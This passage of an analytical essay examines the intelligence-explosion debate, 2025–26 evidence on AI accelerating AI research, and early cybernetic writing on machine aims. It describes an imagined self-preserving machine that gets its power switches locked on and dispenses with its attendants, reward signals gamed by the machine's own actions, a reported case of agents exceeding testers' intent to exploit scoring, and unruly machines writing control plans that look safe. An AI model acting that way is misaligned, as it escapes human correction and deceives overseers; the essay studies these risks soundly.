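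Chollet's essay also attacked the idea of general intelligence. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment is the current bottleneck. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

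In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that the no-free-lunch theorem's average includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. The actual world has many regularities, and some methods exploit far more of them than others. For example, a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works only for coins with that bias. A rule that learns from the tosses works for any bias, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads a chance of about two-thirds. People are more general still, because they can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails.

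This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it works less well against the objection about bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's main example of a system that didn't need civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. Like chess, Go has a ready-made test of success, which a machine studying new medicines lacks. A machine studying AI is somewhere in between, since it can run its own experiments but needs computing power for each one.

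Chollet also argued, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that a scientist with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact than one with an IQ of 130. This is some evidence against Chalmers's thesis within the human range. But very few people have such high scores, and all of them work with brains of about the same size and speed. The comparison provides little evidence about a researcher that could run a thousand times faster or make a million copies of itself.

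Chollet's best evidence is the history of science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on the last. The claim is hard to check because nobody has a good unit of scientific progress. If it is right, each new unit of progress takes more work than the one before.

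Suppose each unit of progress takes 10 per cent more research than the last. A workforce that grows by 10 per cent a year then produces steady progress and no explosion. If AI systems do the research, progress can sustain itself when each unit increases the amount of research they can do by at least 10 per cent. Chollet's evidence therefore sets a threshold that self-improving AI would have to reach, but it doesn't show whether AI can reach it.

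### Evidence from AI research in 2025 and 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated this threshold for AI. They measured software progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Better algorithms affect later progress directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which can help find that improvement.

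Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without any additional people or computers if

direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The total on the left is the exponent a, with algorithmic efficiency in place of intelligence. If the direct effect is 0.5 and AI's contribution is 0.4, the total is 0.9 and percentage growth slows down. If AI's contribution rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. Economists have found direct effects well below 1 in fields from farming to semiconductors, which supports Thorstad's point about harder ideas. But those studies have no term like AI's contribution, because crops and chips don't do the research that improves them.

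To estimate the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were each tripling every year, so that a given percentage increase in effort sustains the same percentage increase in efficiency. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to put results from many tests on one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time computing grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so one extra point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

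Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually increases working speed by 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers had reported working about four times as fast with Claude, when its models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold improvement over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point.

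The comparison looks less secure if the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes. The table replaces that rate with other published estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues and keeps the rest of their figures the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | about 18 per cent |
| 3 times (their choice) | about 15 per cent |
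| 3.5 times | about 13 per cent |
| 10 times | about 7 per cent |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would already be enough. But the 9 per cent is probably too high, so this isn't good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster for the same progress, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. "Not yet" is the most reasonable reading of these numbers, but the uncertainty is larger than the gap between 9 and 15.

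Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 study were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Even if an AI built its successor unaided, that wouldn't prove an intelligence explosion was under way, since the successor might be only slightly better.

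Progress might also speed up only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and consider one likely because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. They would expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, but say that researchers still need to document which algorithms benefit most. AI might also become much better at optimising software without becoming much better at the other work the economy depends on.

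Fairthorne's scale effect also applies here. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Some improvements seem to help little until a model uses enough computing power. In an extreme version, better algorithms would raise capability only up to a limit set by the amount of computing power used in training. An AI could then invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for people to build more data centres.

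If AI doubled the speed of AI progress, that wouldn't show that the loop could sustain itself, because the doubling could come from a one-time rise in c while a stays below 1, as when everyone gets a faster tool. A self-sustaining loop, with a just above 1, could begin with a much smaller acceleration.

### What to measure

The most useful experiment would give comparable research teams different AI models but equal staff and computing power. A company could assign the models at random and measure how much each team improved the training of new models. The test would work better with models five points apart on Epoch's index than with models one point apart. At the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a five-point gap should let the team with the better model make about twice as much progress. A one-point gap should make a difference of only 15 per cent, which could easily be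 due to chance.

Researchers would have to measure finished improvements, since faster coding may only move the bottleneck to experiments. They would also have to test those improvements in both large and small models. Companies could help by publishing how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI systems as researchers, and little on the computing used to train models since 2024.

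One such experiment would show whether the loop could sustain itself at that time. Good's claim covers many generations, so the companies would have to repeat the experiment as models improved. If each additional point kept raising research productivity by more than the threshold, even as discoveries became harder, the evidence would favour Good. If the gain per point rose for a few generations and then fell back below the threshold, AI would have gone through the temporary spurt that Chollet predicts because of bottlenecks.

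## Whether people stay part of the work, and for how long

Even if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, people may go on doing part of the work. Licklider and Good agreed about this more than their reputations suggest. Both expected people and machines to work as partners for a time. Good wrote in 1965 that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, "perhaps the best intellectual feats" would come from people and machines working very closely together. His reason, nearly the same as Licklider's, was that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have more imagination. He thought a chess player could already work this way "quite effectively", and would do much better with a program designed for close cooperation from the start.

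Licklider valued the interim for itself, and thought those years should be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind". Good saw it as a stage on the way to his ultraintelligent machine, and expected that by about 1980 the successes of human-machine teams would "encourage the donation of large grants for further development". For Licklider, better displays and shared computers are worth building because people may use them for decades, while for Good much of their value lies in persuading funders to pay for that machine.

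### The dates they gave

Licklider calculated the 15 years of partnership by counting from 1960 to the Air Force group's date of 1980 and subtracting five years for development. He did not report how the group arrived at its date. He himself gave a range of 10 to 500 years for the partnership, which would end it somewhere between 1975 and 2465.

In 1962 Good guessed that machines would be designing their successors and tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. He was apparently more cautious by 1965, when he expected human-machine teams to be attracting money in about 1980 for the development of an ultraintelligent machine. He still thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. People would then stay part of the work for perhaps 15 to 35 years, which is close to Licklider's central figure, though Licklider also allowed for centuries.

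| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force group, in Licklider: machines alone do much military thinking | 1980 | They did not |
| Licklider, 1960: people and computers become close partners | About 1965 | A few shared systems, with about a thousand interactive users by 1968 |
| Licklider, 1960: practical speech recognition | About 1965 | About 1,000 words, with a restricted grammar, in 1976 |
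| Licklider, 1960: a "thinking center", and later a network of them | 1970–75 | The Arpanet linked dozens of sites by 1975, but without whole libraries |
| Good, 1962: machines design better machines and transform science | 1978 | They did not |
| Good, 1965: large computers reach a billion pulses a second | 1980 | Ordinary processors reached it in 2000 |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By the end of 2000 | Nobody built one |

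Licklider's forecasts about equipment were mostly off by a few years, and his 500-year range was so wide that it could hardly be wrong. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), he repeated a maxim that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. His hopes for speech recognition fit the first half of the maxim. The Air Force date was far too early. As late as 1991, DART, one of the American military's best-known successes with AI, was a program that helped human planners schedule transport for the Gulf War.

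Good didn't derive his date of 1978, but his essay gives reasons for optimism. Programmers could by then change a program in minutes instead of weeks, which was one reason he expected eight years of exponential growth in the research. He also relied on the great speed of electronic components. He considered it very important whether people could program a computer in ordinary typed language, which he believed would be possible if and only if machines could translate almost perfectly.

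The growth in research soon faltered. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. American funding for it then collapsed. James Lighthill's critical report of 1973 did similar damage to AI research in Britain. Good's link between programming and translation has held up better than the date he gave. In the early 2020s, language models began to write useful programs from instructions in ordinary language, and the same models could also translate well.

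Good's reliance on speed was also a mistake. The Cray-1, the most famous supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million pulses a second. Processors reached a billion pulses a second in the last year of his forecast, but no ultraintelligent machine followed. One reason is that a single fast processor doesn't provide the parallel processing that Good thought the machine would probably need. Researchers also had no widely used method for training neural networks with many layers until the mid-1980s.

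Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some early researchers were also optimistic because they thought it would be fairly easy to learn how the human mind works. Good was more cautious. He said designers needed to understand more about the brain or thought, and he called his own theory speculative. But the dates he gave left little time for that research.

A forecast of "more probable than not" can be reasonable and still fail. If Good meant 60 per cent, he should have expected to be wrong two times in five. But his guess of 1978 also failed. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he still expected the machine "within a few decades", but more than five decades later nobody has built it.

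Good's prediction about money came true, but much later than he expected. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. This was the kind of feat Good had in mind, but it didn't bring large grants for thinking machines. Much larger sums arrived after 2022, when millions of people began to use language models as assistants. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Anthropic sells models that work with people, and it uses them to develop models that may need people less.

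### When a person stops improving the result

A machine that outperforms any person can still do better with a person's help if the person catches some of its mistakes without overruling too many of its right answers. Suppose the machine is right with probability *q*, and a reviewer corrects a share *h* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its right ones. The team is right with probability *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*h*, which is higher than *q* only if *f* is less than *h*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The table assumes the reviewer corrects half of the mistakes.

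| How often the machine is right | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before the team does worse |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who changes one right answer in twenty to a wrong one therefore helps a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time but harms one that is right 99 per cent of the time, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

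Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. In June 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers, and he thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov attributed their win to skill in directing the machines towards the positions that needed a deeper search.

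There is no agreed date when people stopped adding strength to human-machine chess teams. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, these teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42, though the totals depend on how many of each took part. In a 2017 event, a program reportedly came first and the best team third. Correspondence players may consult computers for days over a single move, and nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, so a person who still understood something the computer missed would have little chance to show it in the results. The mid-2010s is a reasonable estimate for when people stopped helping, which would mean they remained useful in top-level chess for nearly 20 years after a machine beat the world champion in a match.

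Most people who work with AI have much less practice at it than freestyle chess players. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts an average combined result at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone. The combination still scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone.

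The average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination improved on the people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54. Combining people and AI reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it by an average of 0.19 in creative tasks, such as producing text or images. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the range of uncertainty for the gain on them included zero.

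In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. The results are good evidence against that arrangement when the AI is clearly better than the person. They are weaker evidence against Licklider's proposal, in which the person and the machine would each do the parts of a job they do best, because hardly any of the experiments divided the work that way.

Two later medical trials also compared the team with the machine alone. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases that required decisions about treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of several points, in either direction, between doctors with GPT-4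 and GPT-4 alone.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested 1,298 members of the British public. Language models given a written medical scenario named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models about the same scenarios did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their normal methods. People would still be needed in practice, because a real patient has to describe the symptoms, whereas the models working alone received a complete description. The failures arose mainly in the conversation between person and model, where Licklider expected the most serious difficulty.

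Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier, so they may understate what newer models can do alone or with a partner. Trials of programmers often don't test AI working alone. In 2025 METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on 246 tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR saw signs of a speed-up but couldn't measure it reliably, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

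### The human share of AI research

AI research matters most to Good's argument, and the main figures come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic rates its own work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

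The 26 per cent that Chan and colleagues cite for August 2026 is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, a level close to the partnership Licklider described.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the person did the thinking before writing anything down. Even an accurate rating of 26 per cent wouldn't mean that Anthropic could do a quarter of its research without people, since AL4 includes a human supervisor.

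OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. A program made these time estimates and judged which tasks had succeeded.

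That figure is hard to interpret, because a researcher may step in when the agent would have succeeded anyway. It also leaves out failed tasks, which might have succeeded with more help. OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, but this measures the amount of text, and a decision to abandon a project can take very few words.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A change in office hours may be more revealing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold them to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers still needed help, but they apparently got more of it from agents.

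METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week outside investigation, supports the view that people are still important. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the benefit came from people using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

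METR is independent, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where people have less to add.

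The human part of the work has changed a great deal since 1957, when Licklider recorded how he spent his working time. Most of it went to preparation that a computer could do. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and engineers were spending more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions inside and outside the company. In these sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

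Human attention has become a limit as a result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. If the agents needed no input, a session could in principle finish in about a fifth of the time. This creates pressure to leave people out even where they improve the result, because an agent that works alone may get more done in a week despite making a few more mistakes.

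### How to tell when the interim is over

The interim is over in a field when the best available machine does the work at least as well alone as with skilled people. Beating a person working alone isn't enough, as human-machine chess showed in the years after Deep Blue. The comparison should give both sides the same time and computing power, and use people who have practised working with the machine. It should also include choosing the problem and judging whether the answer is right, because if people do those parts in advance for both sides, the test leaves out much of what they contribute.

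OpenAI or Anthropic could run such a test on long research tasks. They would forbid people to intervene in a random half of the tasks, then have judges assess the results without knowing which tasks had allowed help. Suppose agents succeeded at 70 per cent of tasks with help and 40 per cent without it. People would clearly still matter, and about 40 tasks in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures were 70 and 69 per cent, reliably detecting the gap would take about 33,000 tasks in each group. A company would probably stop asking for help long before anyone had enough evidence to show that the help was worthless.

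The test would have to cover whole projects as well as tasks. OpenAI wants an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If such a system chose its own questions for a year, and its results were as useful as those of teams of people and machines with the same computing power, this would strongly suggest that the interim in AI research had ended. A higher share of machine-written code would be much weaker evidence, because people might still be choosing what to build. The number of people employed is also a poor guide, because a law might require a human signature that adds nothing, and a company might cut staff who were still improving the work.

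The interim can end at different times in different fields. People might remain useful in medicine for decades after they have nothing to add to the design of AI systems, and Licklider could then be right about medicine. Good's explosion only requires the interim to end in the work of designing and building better machines.

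## Who sets the machine's aims

A machine that can do research without people still needs an aim, and people may go on choosing that aim after they have nothing else to add. In 1960, Licklider wrote that people would set the aims "at least in the early years", but he didn't say who would set them after that.

He also wanted people to instruct computers by goals, as they instruct one another, which leaves more decisions to the machine than it seems to. Suppose a commander orders fuel for an airfield by Friday. The machine has to choose the route, the lorries and which other deliveries can wait. Each choice sets a smaller goal that the commander did not set. A human supply officer would leave the hospital's generator fuel alone without being told, but a machine will do so only if somebody has written that rule down or it has learned it in some other way.

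Licklider's partnership has a safeguard, because people also "define criteria and serve as evaluators" while the work goes on. The commander can look at the plan on Wednesday and give the hospital its fuel back. But checking takes time, and Licklider wanted computers partly for decisions that people have to make in minutes. If the machine makes 1,000 choices an hour and the commander can judge only 20, most go unchecked.

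### The signal and the goal in Ashby's theorem

In Ashby's 1956 paper, which Conant reprinted under the heading *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the designer chooses the test of success before the search begins. Because the selector then works "without further reference to the designer", the result can only be as good as that test.

According to the theorem, if the whole system settles, the test reads "acceptable". The theorem has no term for what the designer wanted. Let W be the set of states he wants, and A the set in which the success signal is on. The final state is in A, but it is certain to be in W only if every state in A is also in W, which means that the signal never comes on without the wanted condition. Ashby assumes this when he stipulates that the signal appears if and only if the condition holds. The "only if" rules out a false success, while the "if" just keeps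 the machine from passing over good answers.

For example, suppose a machine has to warm a cold hall, and its signal to stop comes on when a thermometer on the wall reads 20 degrees. It can try 2,000 combinations of valves and fans. Ten of them warm the hall, and another 40 only blow warm air over the thermometer. If the machine tries combinations at random, it will stop after 40 trials on average. The thermometer will read 20 degrees, as the theorem requires, but four times out of five the hall will still be cold.

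A second thermometer at the far end of the hall would help. If only two of the 40 bad combinations give acceptable readings on both thermometers, the machine will succeed 10 times out of 12, but it will need about 167 trials on average. A more reliable signal therefore lengthens the search, and Ashby was already worried about how long it would take.

Good suggested a check of this kind in a note to his 1962 essay, where he asked when a machine should reinforce itself. He proposed that a machine that sorts objects into classes should strengthen its method if the objects in each class also share properties that it didn't use to sort them. For example, a machine that groups animals by the shape of their teeth could check whether the animals in each group also eat the same food. This is a good test of whether the groups are real, but it can't show that anyone wanted the animals sorted that way.

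Ashby's design has some protection against a faulty signal. If the thermometer sticks at 20 degrees for a minute and then recovers, the selector starts changing things again, so a temporary error only interrupts the search. But an error that lasts as long as the machine's setting ends the search. The main danger is therefore errors that the machine's own actions cause and sustain, like the warm air on the thermometer.

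In an economy, such errors would be hard to prevent. Ashby draws the machine's action on the economy and the signal it receives as separate lines, but the officials who count the unemployed work in the same economy that the machine is rearranging. If it cuts their budget and they miss half the people out of work, the signal may come on and stay on.

Even with perfect measurement, the conditions may not include everything people care about. Ashby's three conditions covered unemployment, violent crime and family income, and a country could meet all of them with forced labour and a curfew. The designer could add a condition against forced labour, but he would have to think of every such case in advance, and Ashby wanted the machine because it would find arrangements nobody had thought of.

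### Ashby's warning of 1948

Eight years earlier, Ashby had worried about a machine with aims of its own. The first chapter of Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) opens with lines from Ashby's 1948 article in *Electronic Engineering*, "Design for a Brain". Ashby says there that building a synthetic brain now takes little more than time and labour, and that such a machine might one day explore subjects too subtle for people, and then asks, "How will it end?"

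The warning comes between these lines, in a passage Pickering's epigraph omits. Ashby thought the most serious danger in such a machine would be its selfishness. It would judge an action by how the results affected itself, whether or not they benefited people. People would train it to serve them at first, but if it developed its own powers, it would sooner or later recover from this training.

Ashby imagined a machine in charge of social planning. It gradually devotes more of its orders to the supply of electricity and the price of valves, since it needs both. It suggests that people bury it deep underground for safety and lock its power switches in the "on" position, and they agree to both. By the end, the machine may have decided that it no longer needs its human attendants, and people may not have noticed.

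This follows from the homeostat, whose test of success was whether its own four magnets were stable. TIME reported in January 1949 that Ashby contrasted the homeostat, which acted on its own, with calculating machines, which merely take orders. In the 1948 article he had called the brain "an acting machine", meaning that it gets information and "then it does something about it". A machine that acts and judges the results by its own condition will tend to look after itself, even if nobody built in a wish to survive.

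In 1956 Ashby tied the machine's resting state to a condition in the outside world, such as the number of unemployed. This partly answers his earlier warning, though he doesn't present it as an answer or return to the danger. By his own definition, the whole system can rest only when neither part is changing the other, so the process can end only in arrangements where people leave the selector alone. Some of these would be harmless, because people might leave the machine alone when they are content with it, but others would resemble the locked switches.

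Ashby answered his own question in 1948 by saying that "the simplest way to find out is to make the thing and see". That advice was reasonable for four magnets on a bench but is poor for a machine that plans a national economy, because people may be unable to switch it off by the time they see the results.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener (1960) brought the question to a wide scientific readership with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published that May, two months after Licklider's paper. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* traces the article to a speech he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, which he opened with Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would out-evolve people. Wiener's own argument was about learning and speed. According to the article's subtitle, learning machines "may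 develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener argued that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The war game in Norbert Wiener's paper has the same gap as Ashby's theorem. Generals might train a machine on a game whose rules for victory don't match what they want for their country. The machine could then choose a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and destroys the nation. If the rules give a point for each enemy base destroyed and deduct nothing for a city lost at home, a plan that destroys twelve bases and loses the capital beats one that destroys eleven and saves it. Wiener compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because it keeps following the order and he can't make it stop.

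Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to outplay him, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer also specified.

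Samuel's reply is mostly true but doesn't answer Wiener's point. The machine in the war game needs no will. It carries out exactly the intention its programmers specified, and the country loses its capital because that intention was the wrong one. Subsidiary intentions make this worse because the programmer doesn't see most of them before the machine acts on them. A program told to win on points may derive the intention of leaving the capital undefended while following the programmer's rules throughout.

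Samuel's own program kept the aim he gave it, which was to win at draughts, and learning changed only how it pursued that aim. He was right about that much, but wrong if he meant that nothing new comes out, because the program found ways of playing that he hadn't put in. The program's fixed aim is some evidence against Ashby's fear that a machine will recover from its training. The evidence is limited, because a draughts program can affect only the board and the rules define winning perfectly, so it could not gain by changing how anybody counted the score.

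Samuel (1981) kept his opinion. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener as level-headed, and feared that recent developments would have greatly increased Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation". But the obsession was not new in 1960. Vice quotes Wiener as writing in 1949 that every degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener seems to mean by "defiance" that the machine has a mind of its own, which is the idea Samuel attacked. The war game is a better argument because it doesn't require the machine to have a mind of its own.

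In a later interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". He said people were so impressed by the word "machine" that they didn't work out what they could safely leave to one. On this view, the fault lies with whoever writes the rules of the war game without thinking them through.

A recent case resembles the war game more than the genie. In August 2026 METR examined AI agents that had gone far beyond what their testers intended during a security test, and found that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by how the test was scored. If training rewards high scores, finding out how the scoring works is a natural subsidiary intention, in Samuel's sense, and agents could form it without resenting their testers. One incident can't establish how common such behaviour is, and METR had to infer the agents' motives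 from what they wrote and did.

### Good's single oracle

Good discussed the machines' aim in 1959, in the same passage as his first published account of the explosion. He wrote that whether people got a Utopia or were exterminated would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". These two statements are consistent if the machines handle everything according to the aim people give them. But people give an aim only to the first machine. That machine designs the second, the second designs the third, and each has to pass the aim on to the next.

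Even a small chance of losing the aim at each generation would add up. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If each machine has a 99 per cent chance of passing the aim on intact, and the chances are independent, the aim survives all 49 with a probability of 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61 per cent. The odds would be higher if the machines became better at passing on the aim as they improved, but Good gives no reason to expect this or to doubt it.

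In 1962 Good wrote that such machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if people motivated them properly. They would need to, because they would have caused overpopulation by eliminating disease and put people out of work by designing efficient robots. The robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, so every order would pass through a main machine first.

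Good added that the suggestions should be sensible and should come from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was joking, but people do often judge advice by the adviser's standing, especially when they can't judge the advice itself. An impressive box would make them follow bad suggestions as readily as good ones. In 1965 he expected people to fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" to love them, which would be unlikely to make them more critical of the machines' advice.

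Good's main political proposal was that there should eventually be a single "futuristic oracle" controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide" to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government.

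Good never explains why the machines would decide to merge. Playing well doesn't make two chess programs agree to a draw. If each government had told its machine to protect the nation's interests, each machine would join the other only on terms that favoured its own side, and greater intelligence would make both bargain harder. They would merge easily if both already had the aim of serving human beings in general, so the machines would need the aim of 1959 before the summit of 1962. If the machines decide on the merger themselves, it isn't clear what the United Nations would control afterwards. Somebody would still have to decide what to ask the oracle for, and the UN's leading members disagreed about most things in 1962.

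A single oracle also takes away one of the few ways people would have to check its advice. Suppose two machines answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and they will disagree on another 18 per cent, which alerts people to look more closely. If the two merge into a machine that is no better than either, its answers will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, with no disagreement to alert anyone. Real machines built by similar methods would share many errors, so the benefit of having two would be smaller. Good was weighing that benefit against the danger of a war between the machines, and he may have been right that war was the worse risk.

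### Asking the machine how to control it

By 1965 a condition had replaced the oracle. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected the machine, rather than people, to work out the method of control.

But people can use this advice safely only if they already have reason to trust the machine, and they need the advice less if the machine is trustworthy. Advice from an untrustworthy machine may add to the danger, like the suggestion in Ashby's story that people should lock the switches.

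Good's way of weighing evidence makes the difficulty precise. Suppose people put the odds that the machine is docile at 3 to 1. It gives them a plan for its own control, and experts find nothing wrong with it. The odds are then multiplied by the chance that a docile machine's plan would pass inspection, divided by the chance that an unruly machine's plan would. If both plans would certainly pass, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and people have learned nothing. If a docile machine's plan would certainly pass but the experts would catch half of unruly machines' plans, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. If they would catch nine-tenths, the odds rise to 30 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

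So any extra confidence comes from the experts' ability to spot a bad plan, and an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than them at writing plans that look safe. The check is still useful because checking a plan is often easier than finding one, as in the problems that suit Ashby's amplifier. The machine might supply a mathematical proof that the plan works, and a simple program could check each step. But the proof would cover only the conditions people had thought to state, so it would have the same gap as a list with no rule against forced labour.

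Good might reply that he meant something more modest. "Docile" once meant teachable, and he expected an instructor to train the machine from the start with rewards and punishments. By the time it became ultraintelligent, people would have known it for years. They could ask it early on how to control it, while they could still judge the answers, and tighten the controls as it learned. On this reading, which is the best case for his condition, the machine's advice adds to the control people already have.

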